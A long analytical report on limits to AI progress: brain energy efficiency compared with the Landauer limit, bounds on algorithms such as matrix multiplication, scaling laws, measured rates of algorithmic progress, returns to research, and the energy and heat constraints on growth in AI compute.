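Neuroscientists have measured some of what Cannell and his critics argued about. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the cortex's energy use by function. They measured energy in ATP, the molecule that cells make from glucose to power their work. They counted as computation the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs and determine when to fire, and as communication mainly the energy used to send the resulting spikes over long distances.

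*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, the preprint of the same work, estimates that computation uses 0.1 watts and communication 3.5 watts. This split depends on the paper's definitions and on uncertain biological data. A year earlier, Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much.

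Chips also use more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a paper on copying features of neurons in AI systems, cites an extreme case in which fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Better arithmetic alone would therefore save little energy in either brains or chips. Cannell was right to emphasize wires so heavily, even if his minimum for them does not hold.

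Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computation falls short of the ideal number of bits per joule by a factor of 10^8. Their 2020 version allows a rough check, since it gives a rate of at least 7 bits per second for each neuron. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so 0.2 watts supports about 10^11 bits per second. That is 1.8 × 10^−12 joules per bit, or about 600 million times the Landauer limit at body temperature.

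Insects also use far more energy per bit than the Landauer limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites work by Laughlin and colleagues on blowflies, in which one bit of visual information took about 5 × 10^−14 joules, or about 17 million times the limit. The paper equates this with 10,000 ATP molecules, which cannot be right, because that many would release only about 10^−15 joules. If the ATP count is the correct figure, the fly would still use about 300,000 times the limit.

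These factors do not directly refute Cannell, because they measure the information a neuron passes on, not the work of producing it. A neuron that combines thousands of inputs into one spike discards most of the information it receives. The brain therefore looks very wasteful if we count only the output, but much less so if we count every multiplication at every synapse.

### A claim that the brain has almost reached the limit

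Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, counted far more. Their preprint describes a model in which groups of neurons store information in repeating patterns of electrical activity, and concludes that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. The calculation is short:

6.24 × 10^18 FLOP per second × 128 bits × 2.97 × 10^−21 joules ≈ 2.37 watts

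They compared this with 3 watts, an estimate of the power the brain uses for computing and communicating. The multiplication is correct, so the claim depends on the figures used for operations per second and bits per operation.

Ma and Guo calculated the operations rather than measuring them. They estimated that the brain can store 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, assumed that it works through all of this memory every 50 milliseconds, and divided by the size of the three 64-bit numbers in each operation (two inputs and a result). The storage estimate assumes that a neuron can distinguish events separated by the Planck time, 5 × 10^−44 seconds, which is far shorter than any interval ever measured. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and their own simulations advanced in steps of 0.01 milliseconds. The timing of one event within a 20-millisecond window can carry about 138 bits if it is resolved to the Planck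 time, but only 11 if it is resolved to 0.01 milliseconds.

The figure of 128 bits per operation comes from assuming that the brain erases two 64-bit inputs each time. Nothing suggests that synapses work at 64-bit precision, and Cannell gives a range of 4 to 8 bits. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Basis | FLOP per second | Bits erased per FLOP | Landauer minimum | 3 watts as a multiple of the minimum |
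|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Guo's highest storage estimate | 6.24 × 10^18 | 128 | 2.37 W | 1.26 |
| Their conservative storage estimate | 6.9 × 10^15 | 128 | 0.0026 W | 1,150 |
| Previous highest estimate of storage (10^15 bytes) | 8.3 × 10^14 | 128 | 0.0003 W | 9,500 |
| Carlsmith's central estimate, with 10 erasures | 10^15 | 10 | 0.00003 W | 100,000 |

Even their conservative storage estimate uses the Planck time, so the multiple of 1,150 is probably still too low.

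Ma and Guo's figures also imply an implausibly high rate of bit erasure. Erasing 128 bits in each of 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second comes to 8 × 10^20 bits per second. They assume 86 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, so every synapse would have to erase nearly two million bits per second. Neurons in their main simulation fired 167 times per second on average, so each synapse would have to erase about 11,000 bits per spike.

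A journal version, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026), keeps the factor of 1.26 and the Planck time, but describes the 2.37 watts as "merely a rough reference". It also presents the brain's closeness to the Landauer limit as evidence for the storage estimate, which is circular because the brain appears close to the limit only if that estimate is right.

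## Limits on algorithms and the room left in AI software

A human brain learns its skills with far fewer operations than some forecasters expect future AI systems to need. If AI developers found equally good learning algorithms, effective compute would rise without changing the hardware. The limits on how far algorithms can improve are mathematical rather than physical. Mathematicians have found the exact limits for some problems, but nobody has found them for learning human skills.

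### Sorting, a problem at its limit

Suppose an algorithm sorts a list of n items by comparing two of them at a time. The fewest comparisons it can manage follow from a counting argument:

1. The items can start in n! different orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The algorithm has to tell all of these apart, because each one needs a different rearrangement.
2. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can produce at most 2^k different sequences of outcomes.
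3. Therefore 2^k must be at least n!, and k must be at least log₂(n!).

Any comparison sort needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case to sort 1,000 items. Merge sort, an algorithm from the 1940s, never needs more than 8,977, so no comparison sort can improve on merge sort's worst case by more than 5 percent.

The proof covers only algorithms that compare items. A teacher with 1,000 exam papers marked from 0 to 100 can sort them without comparing them, by counting how many papers received each mark and using the counts to work out where each paper belongs. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) estimates that this method, called counting sort, takes about 4n steps for n items, or about 4,000 for the teacher's papers. Like a design limit on a machine, a mathematical limit may apply to only one kind of method.

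### Matrix multiplication, a problem with a gap

For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI, there is still a gap between the best known method and the established limit. The textbook method for two n-by-n matrices uses n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method extends to larger matrices by treating each as a two-by-two matrix of blocks, then dividing those blocks the same way. Each doubling of n then requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight times as many, so the total grows as n^2.807 (log₂ 7 is 2.807). For n = 1,024, Strassen's method needs about 282 million multiplications instead of 1,074 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

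Mathematicians write ω for the lowest exponent that algorithms for multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries and an algorithm must produce every one. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd showed that ω is below 2.3755. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) points out that all the improvements of the next three decades refined their method and together changed only the third decimal place. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound to 2.371177 in August 2026 with help from an AI system. According to *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024), researchers had also proved that the method, in the form that produced the records, could never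 get below 2.3078.

The limit these tiny gains seemed to be approaching applied only to the method. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof, using a different method, that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI credits an unnamed AI model with the work.

Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) give a simpler version of the proof in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. It starts from the fact that multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes essentially only 2a − 1 multiplications. They assign each such product a value that measures how much matrix multiplication it can perform. A certain power of this value is at least a^(4/3) and at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω). Both bounds can hold for very large *a* only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, so ω ≤ 9/4. They also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) contains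 another version, so the upper bound no longer depends on OpenAI's account.

The lower bound is in dispute. On 24 November OpenAI published a second proof, claiming to show that ω cannot be less than 9/4 either. If the proof is correct, any algorithm would need at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. A Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), notes that the accompanying Lean check covers only algorithms without division and that nobody has announced an independent review. According to Xataka, OpenAI had to withdraw three papers in October because of a sign error.

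Others claim that ω is exactly 2. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) attributes this claim to the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, and an October 2026 preprint, *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication*, presents ω = 2 as proved. At least one side must be wrong. Until other mathematicians check the claims, the established range is 2 to 2.25.

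The table shows what each exponent would mean for two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices if an algorithm needed exactly n^ω operations.

| Method or bound | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 3 | 10^12 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| Dupont and colleagues, August 2026 | 2.371 | 3 × 10^9 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10^9 |
| Size of the answer | 2 | 10^8 |

It is not yet known whether an algorithm could save the last factor of ten at this size. Going by the table, AI developers could already save a factor of 1,000, but the table leaves out the constant that multiplies n^ω in each algorithm's operation count. An algorithm with an exponent of 2.25 and a constant of one million would beat the textbook method only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working program based on the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors,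 because their constants are so large, so the new exponent does not make AI chips any faster.

### How many algorithms are already optimal

Sherry and Thompson surveyed progress across computer science by assembling 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family consists of the methods for solving one problem. They included only methods that give exact answers, and counted a new algorithm as an improvement whenever its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size than that of earlier algorithms.

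Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because someone had replaced a method whose cost grows exponentially. For the rest, the gain depended heavily on the size of the problem:

| Size of problem (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
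|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Algorithms improved in rare, large jumps, while hardware improved smoothly over the same decades. These figures ignore constant factors, but Sherry and Thompson counted the actual steps for 65 percent of the algorithm families and found that the constants had not grown systematically, though matrix multiplication is an exception.

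Improvements have become rarer since the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson suggested that some algorithms might already be optimal, or that researchers had found the easy improvements first. Liu's MIT master's thesis, *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (2021), tested the first explanation by collecting the proven lower bounds for the same families. She found that only a few problems still had large gaps between the best algorithm and the bound. *Algorithm Improvement*, a keynote talk about the same 113 problems, reports that nearly two-thirds already have optimal algorithms. "Optimal" here means that no exact algorithm can have a slower-growing worst case, so constant factors may still improve.

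Algorithms can therefore reach limits, and most of the well-known ones have. But the survey has the same selection bias as lists of efficient machines. Researchers can prove an algorithm is optimal only if they can state its problem exactly, and textbook problems are the ones they understand best.

### Why learning has no known bound

A lower bound requires an exact statement of the problem and an argument that covers every possible method. "Do an accountant's job" has no exact statement, and accountants disagree about some of the right answers. Sherry and Thompson left out computer chess and weather prediction for similar reasons, since neither has both a mathematical definition and answers that anyone can verify as optimal.

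Even when a problem is stated exactly, it is often hard to prove a useful lower limit on the computation it requires. The permanent of an n-by-n table is the sum of all the products that take one number from each row and each column. The best known methods for computing it need roughly 2^n steps, or about 10^15 for n = 50. In a 2026 blog post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson described several new results and chose as the most exciting a proof that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as n² log log n. For n = 50, that is only a few thousand operations, up to a constant factor.

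AI systems also have more freedom than the algorithms in these proofs. Most lower bounds apply to the hardest possible inputs and to exact answers, but an assistant has to handle only the cases that arise, and it can make occasional mistakes and still be useful. A learner that lacks K bits of necessary information must still receive at least K bits, but nobody knows K for any profession, or how much computation it takes to turn those bits into skill.

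### The constant in the scaling laws

Researchers have measured how language models improve with size, and their formula does contain a floor. In 2022 a DeepMind group led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted the equation

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The group's values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

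Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows its predicted loss and that of a model with ten times as many parameters trained on ten times as many tokens, which would take 100 times as much computation to train.

| Part of the loss | Chinchilla | Ten times the parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^0.34 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B/D^0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
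| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Using 100 times the computation halves the part of the loss above E, which is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A loss of L means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens. That number is about 6.9 for Chinchilla, 6.1 for the larger model, and 5.4 for a perfect predictor.

E measures the unpredictability of the text itself. If a letter begins "Yesterday I had lunch with", no amount of intelligence can determine the name that follows. E therefore depends on the kind of text and on how the developers split it into tokens. Its estimated value also depends on the fit. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the equation to data they had reconstructed from the DeepMind paper's graphs, and estimated E at 1.82. By their fit, Chinchilla was 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.25. Sandberg and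 colleagues described the same problem for S-curves, whose ceilings are hard to estimate from early data.

The minimum loss, E, does not limit how capable a model can become. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a weak model can only guess among 1,000 equally likely answers. Learning to solve every such problem would reduce the average loss by ln(1,000)/10,000, or about 0.0007, too little to notice in the table above. Loss is also a poor way to compare models with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predict the next token worse than even fairly small language models, which at the time could do very little of the work that people do. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems, and E does not measure how often a model can be right.

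### Tasks that may be unpredictable for anyone

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to surpass people by a wide margin, as it has in chess, in relatively few real tasks. In many others, they argue, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and human performance is already near the limit this sets. They predict, for example, that AI will not forecast elections and other political events meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams.

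Simple arithmetic shows how such a limit works. A common way to score forecasts is the squared error, where lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

For an event with a true probability of 70 percent, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 60 percent scores 0.22. The unavoidable part of the score is so large that the difference in skill hardly shows, but that difference may still be valuable. If the weaker forecaster sells bets at 60 cents that pay one dollar when the event happens, the better one can buy them and make an average profit of 17 percent.

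The unavoidable part of the error also depends on what the forecaster knows. A five-day weather forecast is now about as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980, because meteorologists have better measurements and faster computers. Much of the error that had looked like chance came from what forecasters didn't know. Nobody has measured how much of the error in political forecasts also comes from missing knowledge, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is still an open empirical question.

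Their argument is weakest where chance plays no part in the result, as with the validity of a mathematical proof. OpenAI's bound on ω, for example, improved on a record that specialists had barely moved in 36 years. Even where accuracy has a ceiling near the human level, an AI system that reaches it may work faster and more cheaply than people.

### How fast AI software has been improving

The ceiling on algorithmic progress is unknown, but researchers can measure how quickly the computation needed for a given result has fallen. Epoch AI compares several estimates of this rate. The best known comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. The paper uses a statistical model to relate the size, data and date of published language models to how well they predict text. A later paper by Ho and others (2025) measured ability by test results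 instead. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) also used a statistical model. Aaron Scher (2025) picked a level of ability and tracked how much computation successive models needed to reach it.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and others (2025), main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
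| Ho and others (2025), other methods | 10 and 20 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher (2025), median | 16 times | 2 to 200 |

The range in the last row belongs to Scher's overall guess of 20 times a year. Such estimates can go as high as the figure in the title of his post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The word "catch-up" is important because his method measures how little computing power developers need to reproduce an ability that some model already has, which may be much easier than reaching a new one.

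One reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance, and training it took about 3 percent of the computation used to train the teacher. Counting only the small model's training gives a thirtyfold gain, but developers could not have achieved it without first training the large model.

The estimates also rest on few data points. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating that gain over a year gives a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. That figure is implausible, but less extreme accidents of timing affect every estimate of this kind. The post's author, who also worked on the 2024 paper, estimates the true rate at about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

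### Gains that depend on scale

If AI software became 10 times more efficient every year, it would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI points out that the two models use rather similar algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of efficiency gains by removing innovations from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed.

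Most innovations made the small model less than twice as efficient. Together they made it 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network developers used before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, the total gain came to a factor of about 76. The 2024 paper had estimated a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

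Scale may explain most of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers (the design behind today's language models, which relates all the tokens in a passage to one another) at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. It was a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one. They extended this trend to the training runs of 2023:

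| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Everything that does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total, measured logarithmically. A laboratory limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained only a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 from ten years of Moore's law.

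The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers that all include an improvement that doubles efficiency at every size. The efficiency of the series grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to Transformers without the improvement.

These results depend on the trend holding over several orders of magnitude of computation that nobody tested. The largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the total considerably. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence for scale dependence by calling it conclusive, but it usefully cautions that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computation to keep growing. If computation had stopped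 growing, they might have looked for other algorithms.

The same paper gives an extreme model of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't improve performance until T catches up. Vinding's claim that software follows hardware would hold exactly if this model were correct, but the model is at one extreme of a range and nobody has fitted it to data.

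Better data may be the other main source of progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han in September 2026, combined old and new models with old and new training texts. On a simple reading of the results, most of the progress since 2019 came from better selection and processing of text. This need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest gain in the table.

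### The estimate of twelve orders of magnitude

Forethought has tried to estimate how far AI software is from its limit. It concludes that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, in three steps:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. This is Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second over roughly 30 years, or 10^9 seconds.
2. A future model would take 10^29 FLOP to train. Forethought called it GPT-6 and assumed that it would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, human learning would be five orders of magnitude more efficient.
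3. The brain itself is not optimal. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution, as a blind search, is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and better algorithms, which brings the total to between 9 and 15, with 12 in the middle.

All of these numbers are estimates or projections. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, so a lifetime of learning could take 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The 10^29 figure was a projection made in March 2025, before OpenAI released any model under that name, and is about 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If a model could match people after 10^27 FLOP of training, the brain's advantage would shrink by two orders of magnitude. Combining these alternatives with the 4 to 10 from the third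 step gives a total of 5 to 17 orders of magnitude. The third step is the largest. It is also the most speculative, because nobody has observed a learner that is better than the brain in these ways.

The comparison with a lifetime also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth. A developer who starts from a random network may need far more than 10^24 FLOP to match a newborn's brain. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so whatever evolution contributed must fit into a short description, even if finding it took an enormous search.

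Taken literally, the estimate implies that an improvement of 12 orders of magnitude would reduce the training of the 10^29-FLOP model to 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in under two minutes. Training a Transformer takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so 10^17 FLOP would train a trillion-parameter model on about 17,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. No system like today's could learn much from that, so a gain of this size would require a completely different way of learning. The gains could also depend on scale, in which case better algorithms might make a large training run vastly more productive without making a tiny one useful.

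If 12 orders of magnitude really were left, they would last 12 years at a gain of 10 times a year, or 25 years at 3 times a year. Whether progress could go much faster than that depends on how it responds to additional research.

### The returns to research

Economists use a parameter r to describe how the efficiency of AI software responds to research effort. If the total research effort so far doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. With r = 1, doubling the effort doubles the efficiency, and with r = 2 it quadruples it.

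The value of 1 becomes a threshold once AI systems do the research. Suppose that the amount of hardware stays fixed and that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 |

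Progress accelerates above 1, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, and slows down below 1. Falling research productivity of the kind that Bloom and colleagues measured can occur on either side of this threshold, so it doesn't show whether progress will accelerate or slow down.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Many of them assume that software improves threefold a year. A tenfold improvement would roughly double r, since r depends on the logarithm of the gain. Scale dependence has the opposite effect. If part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, researchers contributed less of it, and r is lower than it seems. Researchers also need computation to test ideas, so doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips may not double the research.

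A ceiling on software efficiency eventually forces r down, because no amount of research can double efficiency once it is within a factor of two of the maximum. But how long r stays above 1 depends on how it falls, as two invented examples show. Both start at r = 1.2 with 12 orders of magnitude of room. In the first, r falls in proportion to the fraction of the maximum already reached. It drops below 1 only when efficiency passes a sixth of the maximum, after more than 11 orders of magnitude of accelerating progress. In the second, r falls by 0.1 with each order of magnitude, so progress stops accelerating after two orders of magnitude. Forethought's estimate would not distinguish these cases even if it were exactly right.

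## Energy supply, combined estimates and forecasts

If chips and algorithms stopped improving, AI companies could still compute more by running more chips, as long as they had enough power. Available energy is therefore the third factor in effective compute, and the easiest of the three to measure.

### How much electricity AI uses

According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). That is an average of 55 gigawatts. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) gives the agency's worldwide figure as 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity.

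Data centres' electricity use rose 17 percent in 2025, while world electricity demand rose 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The energy needed for each AI task is falling fast, but more people are using AI, and for more demanding work. The IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026 forecasts that data centres will use 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI-optimised facilities accounting for about 75 percent of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Data centres would then use about 3 percent of the world's electricity.

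The agency also expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030. If that tripling accounts for 75 percent of a 515 TWh increase, they used about 190 TWh in 2025, or 0.7 percent of the world's electricity. This estimate is rough because it combines numbers from two IEA reports.

### How far the energy supply could grow

Forethought estimates that AI chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth before energy ran out. In March 2025, it put AI's share of world electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 percent and assumed this could rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to five.

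If AI already uses 0.7 percent of the world's electricity, its share can grow only 15- to 45-fold before it reaches 10 to 30 percent. The total is then 4.7 to 5.1 orders of magnitude, which still rounds to five.

The 3,000-fold increase would be much harder to supply. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts present energy use at 633 exajoules a year and the sunlight that reaches the Earth at about 5.5 million exajoules a year. Three thousand times present use is 1.9 million exajoules a year, or 35 percent of that sunlight. To supply this much energy, solar panels as efficient as LONGi's record tandem cell would have to cover the entire planet, including the oceans, with no sunlight lost to clouds or the atmosphere.

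Solar panels with an efficiency of 25 percent covering 1 percent of the Earth's surface, about half the area of the United States, would capture roughly 20 times present energy use, ignoring losses in the atmosphere. If AI's share of energy use also rose 30-fold, the energy available to AI would increase by a factor of 600, or just under three orders of magnitude.

Forethought adds nine orders of magnitude for panels in space that capture all the energy the Sun emits. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the arithmetic is sound, but nobody has a plan for building the panels.

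Computers in space also have to get rid of their heat, which they can do only by radiating it, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A flat surface at 300 K radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need a radiator of about 1.1 square kilometres. The radiator would be heavy and expensive, but smaller than the solar panels, which would cover about 2.4 square kilometres at 30 percent efficiency.

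### How much heat the Earth can take

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway, although dark panels on bright sand also absorb some light that the sand would have reflected.

The amount of added heat that would warm the planet by one degree follows from its energy balance:

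1. The Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight it receives and absorbs the rest, or about 3.8 million exajoules a year. At a steady temperature it radiates the same amount back to space.
2. The power that a warm body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. A small rise of ΔT therefore increases the radiation by a fraction of about 4ΔT/T.
3. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 K. One degree of warming increases its radiation by 4/255, or 1.6 percent.
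4. To hold the planet one degree warmer, people would have to release 1.6 percent of 3.8 million exajoules, which is about 60,000 exajoules a year.

That is 95 times present energy use. Starting from the average surface temperature of 288 K instead gives 84 times. Both figures leave out feedbacks, such as the heat trapped by the extra water vapour in warmer air. On standard climate estimates, feedbacks amplify warming by a factor of two to three, so the true figure is probably between 30 and 50 times present use.

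Energy from fuels could therefore grow by less than two orders of magnitude before its heat alone warmed the planet by a degree. Fusion would not raise this limit. The deuterium in the oceans could supply 60,000 exajoules a year for over 200 million years, but the heat would become a problem long before the fuel ran out. Forethought's five orders of magnitude of energy growth on Earth are possible only with solar power.

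Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, waste heat would raise the Earth to the boiling point of water in 67 years. This would take about 22,000 times present energy use. But they apply the recent growth rate of data centres, 15 percent, to all 633 exajoules of the world's energy use. That total has grown by about 2.1 percent a year since 1964, and at that rate even the 95-fold increase would take more than 200 years. Data centres growing at 15 percent a year would need about 70 years to release that much heat by themselves, and by then they would be using nearly 100 times as much energy as all of humanity does today.

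### A countdown of six and a half years

Two papers from 2026 put a heat limit much closer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, its main bottleneck in the coming decades will be the Earth's limited capacity to absorb heat. In the sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), they calculate how long is left:

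0.3 °C × 4.76 × 10^23 joules per °C ≈ 1.42 × 10^23 joules

1.42 × 10^23 joules ÷ 2.19 × 10^22 joules per year ≈ 6.5 years

The 0.3 °C is the warming left before the planet is 1.5 °C hotter than in pre-industrial times. The next number is the heat needed to warm the upper ocean and the other fast-responding parts of the climate by 1 °C. The 2.19 × 10^22 joules is the Earth's energy imbalance, which is how much more energy it absorbs than it radiates each year.

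This calculation does not include AI. The imbalance comes mainly from greenhouse gases, which absorb infrared radiation that would otherwise carry heat from the Earth into space. Zhu and Zhu call the heat from AI a minor factor at present. Data centres used 1.75 × 10^18 joules of electricity in 2025, about one part in 12,500 of the annual imbalance. If their use keeps growing by 17 percent a year, the heat they release over the next six and a half years will total 0.014 percent of the 1.42 × 10^23 joules.

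Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which runaway growth in AI shortens the countdown to four or five years. A five-year countdown would require data centres to use more than eight times as much energy each year as the year before. By the end, they would use over 100 times as much as all of humanity uses now, and nobody could build enough power stations to supply that in five years.

The countdown also overestimates warming because it leaves out the heat that sinks into the deep ocean. It implies warming of 0.46 °C per decade, well above the 0.2 to 0.3 °C of recent decades. AI can still harm the climate through carbon emissions. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that coal and gas generate close to 60 percent of data centres' power, and that the IEA expects the resulting emissions to rise by 70 percent by 2030. By the first paper's own account,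 computers running on solar or wind power add no new heat, so the supposed limit does not apply to data centres supplied that way.

### An energy argument against superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would need more power than any country can generate. They estimate its power use with a formula:

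E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of a human brain, assumed to be 12 watts. f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work, G is the number of brains the AI must match, and s is how far it must surpass them. The estimate uses s = 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan derived from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its cells and molecules. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and each second of brain activity took more than eight hours to simulate. Scaled up to a human brain with 100 billion neurons, the simulation would use 2.7 gigawatts and run 30,000 times too slowly. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that f is 2.7 × 10^13. Their numbers give about a quarter of that, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by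 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8, not the 9 × 10^8 they print.

The table shows the formula's results for other values of f. The last two rows use Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 FLOP per second is probably enough to match a human brain.

| Basis for f | Power to surpass one brain threefold | Power to surpass 8 billion brains threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, as printed | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
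| The same, with the division corrected | 2.4 × 10^14 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |
| Carlsmith's estimate, on Nvidia's B300 at 16 bits | 1,500 W | 1.2 × 10^13 W |
| Carlsmith's estimate, at the CMOS ceiling for 16 bits | 10 W | 8 × 10^10 W |

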